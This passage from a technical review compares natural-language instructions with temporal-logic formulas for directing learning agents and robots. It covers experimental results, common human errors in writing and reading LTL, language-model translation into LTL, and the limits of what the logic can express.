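The 2021 experiments also show how much pretraining on English helps the translator. The agent learned the 18 tasks one after another, with the same ready-made skills in every case. The second task took 86% fewer training steps than the first when the translator started from a small pretrained language model, but only 6% fewer when the same network started from random values. Composable skills don't help much with new instructions until the agent can identify which ones to combine.

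### A code that the agent develops for itself

The third system, TALAR, has no human-designed task language. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Natural Language-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Inside-out Task Language Development and Translation*, start from the problem that people can phrase the same request in many ways. An agent that reads sentences directly has to learn that the phrasings are equivalent while it is learning to act. TALAR separates these two jobs.

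The agent pushes five coloured balls around a table. Each of the 80 tasks is to move one ball in front of, behind, or to the left or right of another. Each task has 18 phrasings, such as "Push the blue ball to the right of the green ball" and "Can you move the blue ball to the right of the green ball?" The policy was trained on nine of these phrasings and tested on the other nine. A further test used the training phrasings with mistakes, such as a missing "the" or the wrong preposition.

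TALAR learns in three stages. First, a network compares the table before and after a movement and produces a code of zeros and ones. It learns to produce codes that help fill in missing words in a description of the movement, such as the colour in "the ___ ball moved to the left of the green ball". Second, a translator network learns to produce the same code from the description alone. Finally, the translator stays fixed while a policy learns by reinforcement to carry out the tasks from their codes.

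In the main version, the code has the form of a predicate, a statement about named things, such as "left of (red, green)". Two five-digit groups each select an object, and four more digits state which relations hold. Nobody tells the network what those relations should be. Pang and colleagues found that one digit mostly indicated that the destination was the blue ball and another that it was the purple ball, while a third was hard to interpret. The code is therefore structured like logic, but its digits have no predefined meanings, so a user could not write a task in it directly.

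The table compares the main version with two others. In one, the network could fill the code with any zeros and ones, and in the other, with any numbers. The table also includes three agents that learned directly from the sentences. Two used BERT, a pretrained language model, and the third gave every sentence its own label. The figures are success rates in percent, averaged over five training runs.

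| How the policy receives the task | Training phrasings | New phrasings | Phrasings with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| TALAR, predicate code | 99.9 | 78.3 | 76.3 |
| TALAR, other zeros and ones | 99.8 | 77.1 | 75.7 |
| TALAR, any numbers | 99.8 | 78.1 | 66.3 |
| Direct, BERT with zeros and ones | 64.0 | 64.2 | 67.8 |
| Direct, BERT with any numbers | 60.7 | 54.0 | 57.5 |
| Direct, one label per sentence | 86.5 | 47.6 | 62.1 |

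On new phrasings, the main version's success rate was 14.1 points higher than the best direct agent's. The predicate form contributed almost nothing to this gain, since a code that could use any numbers did just as well. The predicate form also seems to matter little for sentences with errors. The predicate code did 10 points better on these than the code that could use any numbers, but other codes made of zeros and ones came within 0.6 points of it. Limiting each digit to two values probably helps because a slightly odd sentence often still produces the same digits.

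The second and fourth rows are the closest to a matched comparison. Both policies receive a binary code of the same length, derived from a sentence with the help of BERT. The direct agent's network learned this code from reward alone while learning to act, whereas TALAR's learned it beforehand from descriptions of what had happened on the tabletop. With this change, the success rate on new phrasings rose from 64.2% to 77.1%.

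Another experiment varied how many phrasings of each task were used in training. With one phrasing, the direct agent whose BERT encoding could contain any numbers succeeded 95.3% of the time. This fell to 63.1% with five phrasings and 60.7% with nine, although the tasks were the same. TALAR stayed at or near 100%. This is good evidence that varied wording hurt the direct agents' performance, and that giving each meaning a single code avoided the problem.

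Some of TALAR's gain may come from extra examples of language in use rather than from its design. Its code and translator were learned from 100,000 movements with descriptions, and Pang and colleagues do not report giving the direct agents this data.

All 80 tasks appeared in training, so the experiment tests only new wording. Even so, TALAR failed on more than a fifth of the new phrasings. Since the policy almost never failed on familiar ones, most of these failures probably happened because the translator produced the wrong code. A simpler network used as the translator did as well in training but was 8.4 points worse on new phrasings.

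### Newer models

These translators and sentence encoders are old. A newer language model would probably translate better than GPT-3.5, but it might also make translation less necessary, because it handles varied wording better than BERT does.

Liu and colleagues more recently tested replacing sentences with logic in robot experiments, though they did not repeat any of these studies. Their software built the formulas from each task's description and the benchmark's symbolic records, so it had more information than a translator that sees only a sentence. Even so, the original Qwen model did worse on CALVIN with logic than with sentences, and logic did clearly better only after specialized pretraining.

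A designer can use a sentence and a formula together. Liu and colleagues also adapted Logic-VLA, which keeps the sentence and adds a formula to it. It completed an average of 3.69 of CALVIN's five subtasks, compared with 3.80 for logic after specialized pretraining and 3.49 for the original model with sentences, although these systems also differed in other ways.

Their results also qualify the finding that a formula without progression is harmful. Across LIBERO-Mem, the robot succeeded in 65% of runs with logic and 45% with sentences, even though its formula stayed the same throughout each run. Unlike the TextWorld agent's formulas, the robot's formulas marked the position of each part in the required order. A fixed formula can evidently help if it adds information and the agent can tell how much of the task it has done.

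### Where the advantage comes from

The studies point to four possible sources of advantage, which depend on formal notation to different degrees.

| Source | Best evidence | Need for formal notation |
|---|---|---|
| One code per meaning | TALAR did well with three kinds of code | None; a list of learned numbers was enough for new phrasings |
| Progress tracking | LTL-GATA fell below the baselines without progression | Probably not essential, but LTL provides exact rules for updating |
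| Composable skills | CERLLA did equally well on new combinations | High; each "and", "or" and "not" must correspond to an operation |
| Extra reward or early endings | LTL-GATA needed one of them to open the cookbook | Low; a programmer could reward the same events by hand |

Using a single code for each meaning helps most when the wording varies but the tasks are familiar. The code alone doesn't enable an agent to carry out a new combination of tasks, so TALAR's results provide little evidence about the systematic generalization that CERLLA tested.

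Work outside the cooking games also supports tracking progress. Vaezipoor and colleagues' agents did much worse without progression, and the interpreter in Sun and colleagues' experiments kept a record of which line came next. Both systems used formal tasks, so the results don't show whether a language model could keep an equally reliable record in English.

Gains from extra reward are easy to mistake for better understanding. LTL-GATA's incentives got it to read the recipe, but they cannot explain why it then used the recipe better than GATA did. The incentives may be more useful where nobody has written rewards for the steps of a task, since a formula and an event detector can supply those rewards.

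The case for formal structure is strongest when tasks are built from parts that can be combined, because CERLLA cannot take a minimum or a maximum until something has identified the "and" or the "or". *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to event detectors. Its agent learns to recognize basic propositions from a limited set of labelled examples, then uses the rules of a formal language to work out what a longer task requires and to reward itself for progress. The paper reports that this worked for kinds of behaviour absent from the labelled examples, in a grid world and with a simulated robot, while systems that learned the meaning of whole tasks end to end failed. The agent still has to practise each new task before it can perform it, because the formal rules define only what counts as success, whereas CERLLA's rules also determine how to act.

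## Can people or language models write the right formula?

People often write the wrong formula, even after studying temporal logic at university. Language models make mistakes too. In a 2025 test, GPT-4o mistranslated about one in eight robot tasks without help. A formal interface therefore moves part of the difficulty from the agent to whoever writes the formula.

### One sentence, several formulas

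In the request "get coffee and go to the office without entering the lab", the ban on the lab could last forever or end when the agent arrives at the office with the coffee. An agent that gets coffee, goes to the office and then enters the lab breaks the permanent ban but not the temporary one.

"Without entering the lab" might also describe only the trip to the office, which would let the agent pass through the lab on its way to get coffee. The word "and" is ambiguous too. Most people would take "get coffee and go to the office" to mean coffee first, but they might do "buy stamps and go to the bank" in either order. Whoever writes the formula has to decide whether the order matters, because "and" in LTL never sets one.

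The table shows which of three short runs each formula accepts. In the last run, the agent visits the office, then gets coffee and never returns to the office.

| Reading | Formula | Coffee, office, lab | Lab, coffee, office | Office, coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban, coffee first | F(coffee ∧ F office) ∧ G(¬lab) | No | No | No |
| Ban ends on arrival, coffee first | ¬lab U (coffee ∧ (¬lab U office)) | Yes | No | No |
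| Ban covers only the trip to the office | F(coffee ∧ (¬lab U office)) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Permanent ban, either order | F coffee ∧ F office ∧ G(¬lab) | No | No | Yes |

A colleague would usually settle these questions from context. If the lab contains dangerous chemicals, the ban is probably permanent. If someone is only worried about spilled coffee, the ban probably ends once the coffee is delivered. Whoever writes the formula has to make these choices in advance and express them correctly.

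### How well people read and write LTL

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied the mistakes people make with LTL. They started the project after a roboticist made an error while introducing LTL in a talk on robot planning, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

In the first round, 90 students wrote questions for each other and answered them. Greenman and colleagues then gave the most revealing questions to 57 other students, to 29 researchers who had used LTL or seen it before, and to 11 more students who explained their reasoning aloud. The students in these later rounds had already used temporal logic in labs and homework. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers.

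| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate English into LTL | 47 | 28 | 47 |
| Translate LTL into English | 23 | 15 | 24 |

Writing formulas was harder than reading them, which is a problem for anyone who wants to give tasks this way. The error rates may overstate the difficulty of an average formula, because the researchers picked questions that provoked mistakes. They also marked some answers wrong that fit another reasonable reading of the English. For example, some students took "Blue will turn on" to mean that the blue light must be off now. But the formulas were short, and real tasks often need longer ones.

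Many of the mistakes came from consistent misunderstandings. The table applies four of them to the coffee task.

| Misunderstanding | Example | What the formula really means | How common it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Always" goes without saying | F(coffee ∧ F office) ∧ ¬lab | The ban covers only the first step | Most common error in writing LTL |
| The second part of "until" may never happen | ¬lab U office, read as "stay out of the lab, perhaps forever" | The agent must reach the office | Half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 |
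| The first part of "until" must stop being true | ¬lab U office, read as "be in the lab on arrival" | The ban simply lapses on arrival | 21 translations into English |
| "Eventually" picks out the first occasion | F(lab ∧ X G(¬lab)), meant as "be in the lab for exactly one step" | The agent may visit many times, as long as the visits stop | 15 students and 4 researchers' answers |

Replacing symbols with English words does not necessarily help. Many of the students used the language Electrum, which wrote the "next" operator as "after". Some of them used "after" to connect two clauses, as in English, which produced a valid formula with a different meaning. Greenman and colleagues later renamed the operator "next_state", and their data suggest this was an improvement.

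### Judging what a formula permits

Someone who cannot write a formula might still be able to check one that a computer has written. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested this with signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL that can also express time limits and numerical thresholds. They first reviewed 25 papers that claimed people could interpret temporal logic. None of the papers had tested the claim on anyone other than their own authors.

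Their own experiment had 62 adult participants, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw 30 positions in a simple game of capture the flag on a grid, each with a formula that restricted the blue team's plans. For each position, they had to say whether every plan that satisfied the formula would win the game. If not, they had to say whether no plan could satisfy the formula or some plans satisfied it and still lost. Everyone received instructions and practice questions with feedback, and earned extra money for correct answers.

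On average, participants were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the formulas in the experiment were valid, so a person who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards this answer, and were usually right about valid formulas and usually wrong about formulas that allowed the blue team to lose. For a real robot, approving a formula that permits harmful behaviour is a worse mistake than rejecting a valid one.

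Participants were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Those who knew formal methods scored higher on average, but they too tended to be overconfident.

Siu and colleagues presented the formulas as symbols, as indented English text and as a decision tree. The format made no significant difference, so unfamiliar symbols cannot be the whole problem. Participants also had to apply the game's rules and imagine every plan that the formula allowed, which is hard however the formula is written. A user who checks a formula for a household robot faces a similar problem, although a simple errand may leave fewer plans to consider.

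In *STL: Still Tricky Logic (for System Validation, Even When Showing Your Work)*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's performance with active learning, a standard teaching method in which learners work on problems themselves. The logic remained difficult, as the title indicates, so a short training session is unlikely to turn an ordinary user into a reliable checker.

### Vague requests in ordinary language

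People who give tasks in their own words avoid these errors but make others. In *Interactive Task and Concept Learning from Natural Language Instructions and GUI Demonstrations*, Li, Radensky and colleagues (2019) asked 58 people, 41 of them non-programmers, how they would tell a phone assistant to do different things under different conditions. One task was to play different kinds of music at different times of day. They showed the tasks mostly as pictures to avoid suggesting wording.

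Although the example instructions contained clear conditions, 33% of the participants who saw only the task used vague or ambiguous ones, such as "if it is daytime". A second group also saw a phone screen with the relevant information, such as the current time. Only 9% of that group used vague conditions, and the others tended to give exact ones, such as "before 7 pm".

People also left out what the assistant should do when the condition was false. This happened in 18% of the descriptions where Li and colleagues expected an "else". "Play upbeat music until 8pm every day", for example, doesn't say what to play afterwards. In another 33%, a person could be expected to work out the missing part.

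A formula would not have removed the vagueness. Someone could write G(daytime → upbeat) without deciding when daytime ends, and the programmer of the event detector would have to decide instead. Formal notation does make some gaps easier to find, because a program can list the conditions for which an instruction specifies nothing, but only the user knows what the agent should do under those conditions.

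### Errors of structure and errors of vocabulary

A translation can fail because its structure is wrong, with "always", "until" or a pair of brackets in the wrong place. It can also fail because a proposition refers to the wrong thing or to something the event detector can't detect. A translator that gets the structure right can still fail because of a single unfamiliar object.

Tuli and colleagues found both kinds of error when they tested GPT-3 on the TextWorld cooking games. Da Vinci, the largest version, translated 93.2% of 234 cases exactly. Another 5.6% had only bracket or spacing errors, and 1.3% had other errors. Ada, a smaller version, got every case wrong, often by inventing propositions such as "ingredient_is_salt_is_diced". These results date from 2022 and concern recipes with very regular wording, so they are mainly of historical interest.

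Hsiung, Mehta and colleagues (2021), in *Generalizing to New Domains by Mapping Natural Language to Lifted LTL*, had already tried to separate the two problems. Neural translators of the time could output only words from a fixed vocabulary, though one design, CopyNet, could also copy new words from the input sentence. Copying works for "go to the park", where *park* can serve as the proposition, but fails when a task needs a compound such as *ball_in_small_bucket*, which does not appear in the sentence. With many objects and attributes, there are too many possible compounds to list in advance.

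Hsiung and colleagues used lifted formulas, which have gaps in place of particular objects. Their system needs one example of each type of task to create a template. To translate a new sentence, it identifies the type of task and the objects, then fills the gaps. They report that this did better than CopyNet on unfamiliar objects, provided that the system could link the words to the right objects. The method solves the vocabulary problem for known types of task, but the experiments covered only seven types, and the system needs an example of each new formula structure.

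A template also repeats any mistake in its example. Hsiung and colleagues translate "make sure the light is on before putting the ball in the small bucket" as F(light_on ∧ F(ball_in_small_bucket)). But an agent could satisfy this formula by putting the ball in the bucket in the dark and then turning on the light, because the ball would still be in the bucket when the light came on. A template made from this example would produce formulas with the same mistake for other objects.

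Lang2LTL, a system from 2023, keeps a similar separation but uses language models. It finds the phrases that refer to places or objects, links each to a proposition, replaces them with placeholders, and then translates the structure. Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ConformalNL2LTL*, compared Lang2LTL with other methods on 182 delivery and transport tasks for robots.

| Method | Correct translations |
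|---|---|
| GPT-4o, building the formula piece by piece | 87.4% |
| Lang2LTL with examples from the new tasks | 82.9% |
| nl2spec, without its usual help from users | 73.2% |
| Lang2LTL with its original examples | 53.5% |

New examples raised Lang2LTL's success by 29 points. Much of this gain probably came from vocabulary, since Sundarsingh and colleagues found that the older systems often produced meaningless propositions without their examples and naming rules. The methods could rank differently on other tasks or in other settings. A planner that turned the sentences directly into actions, with no formula, succeeded 88% of the time, so translation alone brought no advantage here. GPT-4o is well behind the best models of late 2026, which probably make fewer of these errors.

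In their own system, most of the mistakes were misplaced brackets. For "Go to monument 3, take a picture and stay there", the correct formula is F(monument ∧ photo ∧ G monument). GPT-4o wrote F(monument ∧ photo) ∧ G monument, which requires the robot to be at the monument from the first step, so the robot fails immediately if it starts anywhere else. Tuli and colleagues counted formulas with bracket errors as "almost correct", but a misplaced bracket can make a task impossible.

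### Why a wrong formula is dangerous

A formula that makes the task impossible is relatively easy to notice, because the agent never finishes. Formulas that permit too much are more dangerous. Suppose someone forgets the "always" and writes F(coffee ∧ F office) ∧ ¬lab. The formula is grammatical, but ¬lab now applies only to the first step, so the agent can take a shortcut through the lab after that and the software will still record a success. As Greenman and colleagues point out, a tool applies whatever property it is given, whether or not the user wanted it.

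An agent's skill doesn't protect against a wrong formula, because an agent that generalizes well to new formulas will also carry out a wrong one more reliably. Testing may not reveal the error either, because the robot and the formula can be wrong in the same way. If the robot tends to cut through the lab and the formula mistakenly allows it, tests against that formula will not detect the problem.

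Sentences can also lead to harmful actions, and an agent may misread one without giving any warning. But a person or a language model can still compare the original words with the agent's plan. If software translates the sentence into a formula, that comparison is possible only if someone has kept the sentence.

### Asking the user

A system can ask users to clarify their instructions. Li and colleagues built PUMICE, a phone assistant that lets users describe a task in general terms and then asks them to explain any concepts it has no definition for. If a user says "if it is hot", PUMICE can ask what "hot" means, and the user can point to the temperature in a weather app. In a study with 10 people, users with little or no programming experience set up four realistic tasks. The study shows that such conversations are practical, but it is too small to show how often they prevent mistakes.

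Asking users for clarification works only if the system can detect when it is needed. The translator nl2spec lets users correct the translations of parts of a sentence, but it cannot detect which translations need correction, so users have to check them all. This takes time, and users may miss errors.

### Translating back and showing examples

In back-translation, software turns the formula back into English so that the user can compare it with the original request. The evidence that this helps is indirect. People who know LTL make fewer mistakes reading it than writing it, so a check that goes from formula to English may help them. But participants in the capture-the-flag experiment did no better with English text than with symbols. A literal back-translation can also preserve a misunderstanding. If software renders ¬lab U office as "not in the lab until in the office", a user who thinks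 "until" makes the office optional will see nothing wrong.

Example runs avoid this problem because they show consequences instead of wording. For the coffee task, software could show the user a run in which the agent delivers the coffee and then enters the lab. By saying whether this is acceptable, the user shows whether the ban is permanent or ends on arrival, without needing to know any logic. Hsiung and colleagues describe a similar, earlier system by Danas and colleagues. It generates several likely formulas and finds runs that satisfy some but not others, and a person then picks the runs that match the request.

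Greenman and colleagues also think that some of their participants would have avoided errors if asked for one run that satisfied the formula and one that didn't. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes a tool, STL Debugger, that generates an example satisfying a formula so the writer can compare it with what they meant. The team used it to correct their own formulas for dangerous traffic situations. In their experience, it was useful even for people trained in logic, but this wasn't a controlled test. A loophole can also go unnoticed if none of the examples uses it.

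### Asking only when the translation is uncertain

ConformalNL2LTL is designed to request help just often enough to reach a success rate the user chooses. It builds the formula one operator or proposition at a time. At each step, it queries GPT-4o ten times for the next piece and measures confidence by the share of answers that agree.

These shares are not reliable probabilities, so the system calibrates them with a method called conformal prediction. Sundarsingh and colleagues took 200 tasks with known formulas. For each task, they found the lowest share that the correct piece received at any step, from either GPT-4o or a second model, DeepSeek-V3. The task's error score is

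r = 1 − (lowest share for a correct piece).

For a target of 95%, the threshold q is the 191st smallest of the 200 scores. When the system translates a new task, it keeps every candidate with a share of at least 1 − q.

Suppose q is 0.7, so the system keeps candidates with a share of at least 0.3. It has written "F(coffee ∧ F office) ∧" so far, and GPT-4o suggests "always" six times and "not" four times. Both candidates remain, so the system consults DeepSeek-V3 and keeps only those that both models support. If more than one is left, it asks the user to choose. If none is left, it stops and reports a failure.

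The probability of a correct formula is at least the target if new tasks come from the same distribution as the calibration tasks and users always choose the right piece when it is offered. Sundarsingh and colleagues tested this on similar tasks and on new kinds of task, such as relaying messages, answering people's questions and exploring an area.

| Target | Similar tasks: correct | Similar tasks: user helped | New kinds of task: correct | New kinds of task: user helped |
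|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 0% | 79.5% | 3.5% |
| 97% | 96.8% | 2.5% | 80.5% | 4% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 4% | 84.5% | 6% |

On similar tasks, the system came close to or exceeded its targets with very few questions. But without the second model, users had to help with 30% to 36.5% of the tasks.

On new kinds of task, the guarantee no longer applied. With a target of 99%, the system failed on 15.5% of tasks but consulted the user on only 6%, so most of the failures came without a question. A low number of questions therefore doesn't show that the translations are right. Anyone who moves the system to a new job would have to recalibrate it with tasks from that job.

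The guarantee also depends on who decided which formulas were correct. In one test sentence, the robot had to stay out of a certain region until it reached a certain street, "while delivering" a pass from a house to an office. The delivery could happen at any time or only after the robot reaches the street, and these readings need different formulas. Sundarsingh and colleagues chose the first reading and counted the other as an error. They acknowledge that the system may do worse for a user who reads such sentences differently from the person who calibrated it. For the coffee request, it could confidently produce a formula that bans the robot from the lab permanently, when the user wanted the ban to end once the robot reached the office door.

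## What can each form say, and what does it leave out?

A correctly written formula can still fail to express what its user wants. The logic may have no way to state the requirement, nobody may have defined the propositions the formula needs, or the writer may have left out something a person would take for granted. An ordinary sentence can mention almost anything, but the reader often has to work out its exact meaning.

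### A rule for every second day

Suppose a household robot must water the plants every second day, starting today, and may also water them on other days. If each step is one day, *water* must be true at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on. Wolper (1983) proved in *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive* that no LTL formula expresses this kind of rule.

The obvious attempt is

water ∧ G(water → X ¬water) ∧ G(¬water → X water).

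The formula requires the robot to water the plants on the first day and only every second day after that. A robot that watered them every day would follow the instruction but violate the formula.

Wolper's proof considers runs in which the robot waters the plants every day except one. A formula with n "next" operators has the same truth value for all such runs in which the robot waters the plants for more than n days before the missed day. For example, a formula with five "next" operators cannot distinguish a run that misses day 10 from one that misses day 11. Only the run that misses day 10 breaks the rule, so the formula must be wrong about one of them. Adding "next" operators moves the problem to later days. The same argument works for rules about every third day, every fourth day and so on.

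The writer can work around this without changing the logic. For a fixed period, the writer can list the days, as in water ∧ X X water ∧ X X X X water. For an endless task, the event detector could include a calendar that makes a proposition *even_day* true at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on. The detector then counts the days, so the formula can simply be G(even_day → water).

Wolper also compared ways of extending the logic itself. One lets a formula introduce a hidden proposition that serves the same purpose as *even_day*. This makes it extremely hard to decide whether any run could satisfy a formula, because the computation required can grow faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height. Another extension adds operators for repeating patterns, such as "water, then anything, then water, then anything". With these operators, the decision stays in the same complexity class as for ordinary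 LTL, where the memory needed grows at most polynomially with the length of the formula.

Later logics express such patterns with regular expressions, a standard notation for patterns in sequences. In linear dynamic logic, which *Robust, Expressive, and Quantitative Linear Temporal Logics* (2019) describes, the watering rule becomes `[(true; true)*] water`, which requires *water* to be true whenever an even number of steps has passed. Regular expressions alone could express the rule, but *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (2014) points out that they have no direct way to write "not" or "and", which makes them awkward for instructions that combine several requirements.

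Smith and Vardi (2021), in *Automata Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, present a related logic for finite runs and call it more expressive than LTL "at no cost", meaning that it is no harder to decide whether any run satisfies a formula. The claim doesn't cover how hard it is to write a formula or train an agent to follow one. Agents that work from automata, such as StructLTL, could probably accept these richer formulas with little change, since a two-state automaton can track odd and even days. None of the experiments described so far tested this.

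### Degrees, thresholds and priorities

Everyday requests more often contain a preference, such as "the sooner, the better". *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective, including LTL, reward machines and several kinds of numerical reward. It treats an objective as a ranking of policies from best to worst, with ties allowed. By its definition, one way of stating objectives is at least as expressive as another if it can produce every ranking the other can, in every environment with finitely many states and actions.

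LTL ranks policies by their probability of satisfying the formula. Policies can therefore be more or less reliable, but each run either succeeds or fails. If neither the environment nor the policies involve chance, every policy scores 0 or 1, so no formula can rank three policies in strict order.

Suppose one robot delivers the coffee after 10 steps, another after 30, and a third never does. The first two both satisfy the formula F(coffee ∧ F office), so they count as equally good. If the formula has a deadline of 20 steps, only the first robot satisfies it, and the second counts as no better than the third. A discounted reward, which shrinks with every step of delay, can rank all three. If a delivery is worth 1 and each step multiplies its value by 0.9, the robots score about 0.35, 0.04 and 0.

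Agents trained on formulas may hurry even when the formula doesn't specify speed. Cloete and colleagues note that StructLTL's training reward is discounted, which biases the agent towards finishing early. This could be a problem for a user who wants a slow, steady delivery.

Numerical rewards also leave things out. Subramani and colleagues prove that LTL can express some rankings of policies that discounted rewards and reward machines cannot. For example, under a permanent ban on entering the lab, G(¬lab), a policy that never enters scores 1. A policy with a 0.001 chance of entering at every step scores 0, because over an endless run it is certain to enter eventually. It would still score 0 if the chance were one in a billion. A discounted reward cannot reproduce this jump from 1 to 0, because a tiny change in a policy can change its expected reward only by a tiny amount.

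Other formalisms cover other requests, as the table shows.

| Request | What can express it | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| "The sooner, the better" | A discounted reward | Misses some objectives that LTL can express |
| "A late delivery is worth half as much" | A score for each complete run | Someone has to choose the scores, and arbitrary scoring rules are generally intractable |
| "Succeed at least 95% of the time" | A threshold applied to the expected reward | Gives no credit for doing better than 95% |
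| "Safety first, then speed" | A rule for ranking several expected rewards | Full expressive power can require a huge number of rewards |

Scores for complete runs can express anything LTL can, by giving successful runs 1 and failed runs 0. But they cannot express the 95% threshold, because if good runs score higher than bad ones, a policy with more good runs always gets a higher average, even when the user no longer cares about the difference.

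"Safety first, then speed" needs a strict priority if no gain in speed can make up for even the smallest loss of safety. Some such priorities cannot be reduced to a single number. A simple rule might use only two reward functions, one for safety and one for speed, but Subramani and colleagues' proofs allow for a separate function for every combination of state, action and next state. A grid with 49 positions and four actions would have 49 × 4 × 49 = 9,604 functions.

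They argue that none of the 17 options is both broadly expressive and easy to optimize with current techniques. They suspect that the most expressive ones are intractable in general, but did not study this trade-off in detail. They considered only policies that ignore the past, so some of their results may not hold for agents that keep a record of their progress.

A sentence can express any of these preferences in a few words. "Be quick, but safety comes first" is easy to understand, but it doesn't specify whether the robot should take twice as long to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of spilling the coffee. The user has to decide such questions when using the more expressive formalisms, but can leave them open when writing a sentence.

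### Requests with no matching proposition

Subramani and colleagues gave LTL the finest possible vocabulary, because their formulas could refer to every change of state, but a real robot usually has a short list of propositions. With only *coffee*, *office* and *lab*, no formula can express the instruction to avoid waking the baby. Someone has to add a proposition such as *baby_awake* and a detector for it. Some agents learn their detector, as Pannacci and colleagues showed, but they learn it for the propositions in their training formulas.

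A fixed list also makes it hard to refer to "every" or "some" object. "Take every dirty cup to the kitchen" is easy to write in LTL if there are three cups and each has its own propositions, because the formula can cover the cups one by one. If the number of cups is unknown, the request needs first-order LTL, which adds "for all" and "there exists". Cloete and colleagues point out that this logic is undecidable in general, so software cannot turn every such formula into a finite automaton for the agent to follow.

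PlatoLTL, their own system, avoids this problem by keeping ordinary LTL and changing how it represents propositions to the agent. Each proposition is a template, called a predicate, with particular numbers filled in. A robot arm might have the predicate pos(x, y, z) for the position of its gripper. PlatoLTL learns a small network for each predicate, which computes a proposition's vector from its numbers, instead of learning a separate vector for each proposition. If the agent has practised pos(0.2, 0.4, 0.1) and pos(0.3, 0.4, 0.1), the network can produce a sensible vector for the new proposition pos(0.25, 0.4, 0.1).

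Colours work the same way. One of the test worlds describes coloured zones by their amounts of red, green and blue. An orange zone gets numbers between those for red and yellow, which lets the agent relate the new symbol to familiar ones.

This requires someone to list all the predicates in advance, define the range of their numbers and supply a detector that works for any numbers in that range. Any new symbol is therefore a new value of a known property. A robot with predicates for position and colour cannot represent *tea*. Adding a predicate such as holding(drink) would help only if the numbers describing drinks put tea near coffee. If the numbers were arbitrary labels, Cloete and colleagues would expect no advantage over the usual design.

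The experiments compared PlatoLTL with three alternatives. One divided the numbers into bins and learned a vector for each bin, one added the numbers to the agent's observations, and one used the numbers to adjust how the agent processed its observations. The table gives the range of PlatoLTL's success rates on finite tasks. "Guidance" is an extra training reward for getting closer to satisfying a proposition, using rough hand-written measures such as the distance between the gripper and an object.

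| Simulated world | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot among coloured zones | 94.9–99.7% | Little or no benefit |
| Grid with radiation to avoid | 85.5–99.9% | Little or no benefit |
| Two drones visiting positions in space | Still improving when training ended | 84.4–96.2% |
| Robot arm moving coloured cubes | Near zero on most tasks | 75.7–97.1% |

The alternatives generally did much worse, although the version with bins was more competitive in the grid, where each bin matched one square. The good results in the first two worlds support computing vectors from numbers. In the arm's world, success also depended on what the researchers told the agent about getting closer to its goal, because a robot that moves at random almost never picks up the right cube and brings it to the right place at the right angle.

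GenZ-LTL's "reach" and "avoid" readings can also handle new propositions, but the method needs a uniform sensor structure. Cloete and colleagues left the method out of their comparison because their environments, like the simulated warehouse, lack that structure. Both approaches therefore extend the vocabulary only where a designer has found a regular structure in that vocabulary.

### What people add to their instructions

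Someone who asks a friend to tidy up the living room rarely explains what that means. A first formula might be F(cups_away ∧ books_shelved ∧ floor_clear). A robot could satisfy it by throwing the toys in the bin and breaking up a half-finished jigsaw on the floor. The writer can add a ban on throwing things away and an exception for the jigsaw, but each addition requires another proposition and another detector, and the writer may still miss something, such as a letter on the sofa. Cloete and colleagues report from their own experience that such unstated constraints and special cases often disappear when people turn ordinary requests into LTL.

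*Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines* (Acquaviva, Pu and colleagues, 2021) studies how people convey a task in words, using 400 puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In the experiment, one person saw the examples and described the rule in writing. A second person, the builder, received only the description and a new grid. The resulting collection is called LARC.

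For 354 of the 400 puzzles (88%), at least one description enabled another person to produce the right grid, so words alone can convey most of these tasks. Overall, though, builders got the right answer only about half the time, even though the researchers had discarded descriptions whose writers could not solve the puzzle themselves and had let describers see earlier successful descriptions of the same puzzle.

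Acquaviva and colleagues then sampled 532 phrases from the successful descriptions and labelled them with 17 tags. These included tags for loops, conditions and spatial relations, and a phrase could have several. The tags in the table distinguish direct commands from other kinds of help.

| Tag | Purpose | Example, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Tell the builder what to do | Fill every enclosed hole with yellow |
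| Framing | Point out which objects or ideas matter | There are four coloured areas |
| Validation | Let the builder check the result | All the blue boxes should end up touching |
| Clarification | Explain an earlier phrase again to prevent a misreading | Copy the square four times, that is, once into each quarter |

Procedures, framing and validation were about equally common, and clarifications and validations together outnumbered procedures. Procedures, the direct commands, therefore made up well under half of these four kinds of phrase. For comparison, Acquaviva and colleagues cite a finding that only 14% of program code has comments.

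They conclude that human instructions are "expressive yet ambiguous" and that people put extra effort into making them precise. Describers often followed a command with a check or a second explanation, apparently because they expected the command to be unclear. The labels cannot be used to measure how much this helped, because all the phrases came from descriptions that had worked.

People also mix forms of instruction. "Fill every hole" is a command, much like a line in a program, while "all the blue boxes should end up touching" resembles a formula because it states a condition the result must meet. A builder given both can notice when following the command doesn't produce the required result.

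### A larger formal vocabulary

Acquaviva and colleagues also tried to write a programming language for the puzzles. They kept adding commands until they had 103, compared with 33 in the language for an earlier set of tasks, but still could not guarantee that the language covered every puzzle. People could use a general phrase such as "bump into", whereas a programmer had to find the exact command, such as `move_until_touches_block`.

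A larger vocabulary also makes it harder to find the right program. There are 100,000 possible sequences of five commands when the vocabulary has 10 commands, and about 11.6 billion when it has 103. Their best system solved 22 of 183 test puzzles when it had both the examples and a description. With the description alone, no version solved more than one. Without the examples, the software could not check whether a program was right.

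These systems are old, and a modern language model would do much better. But a better search doesn't make it easier to choose a vocabulary in advance. If the language has no command for a spiral, a search can at best find a long combination of commands that draws one.

### Where sentences lose precision

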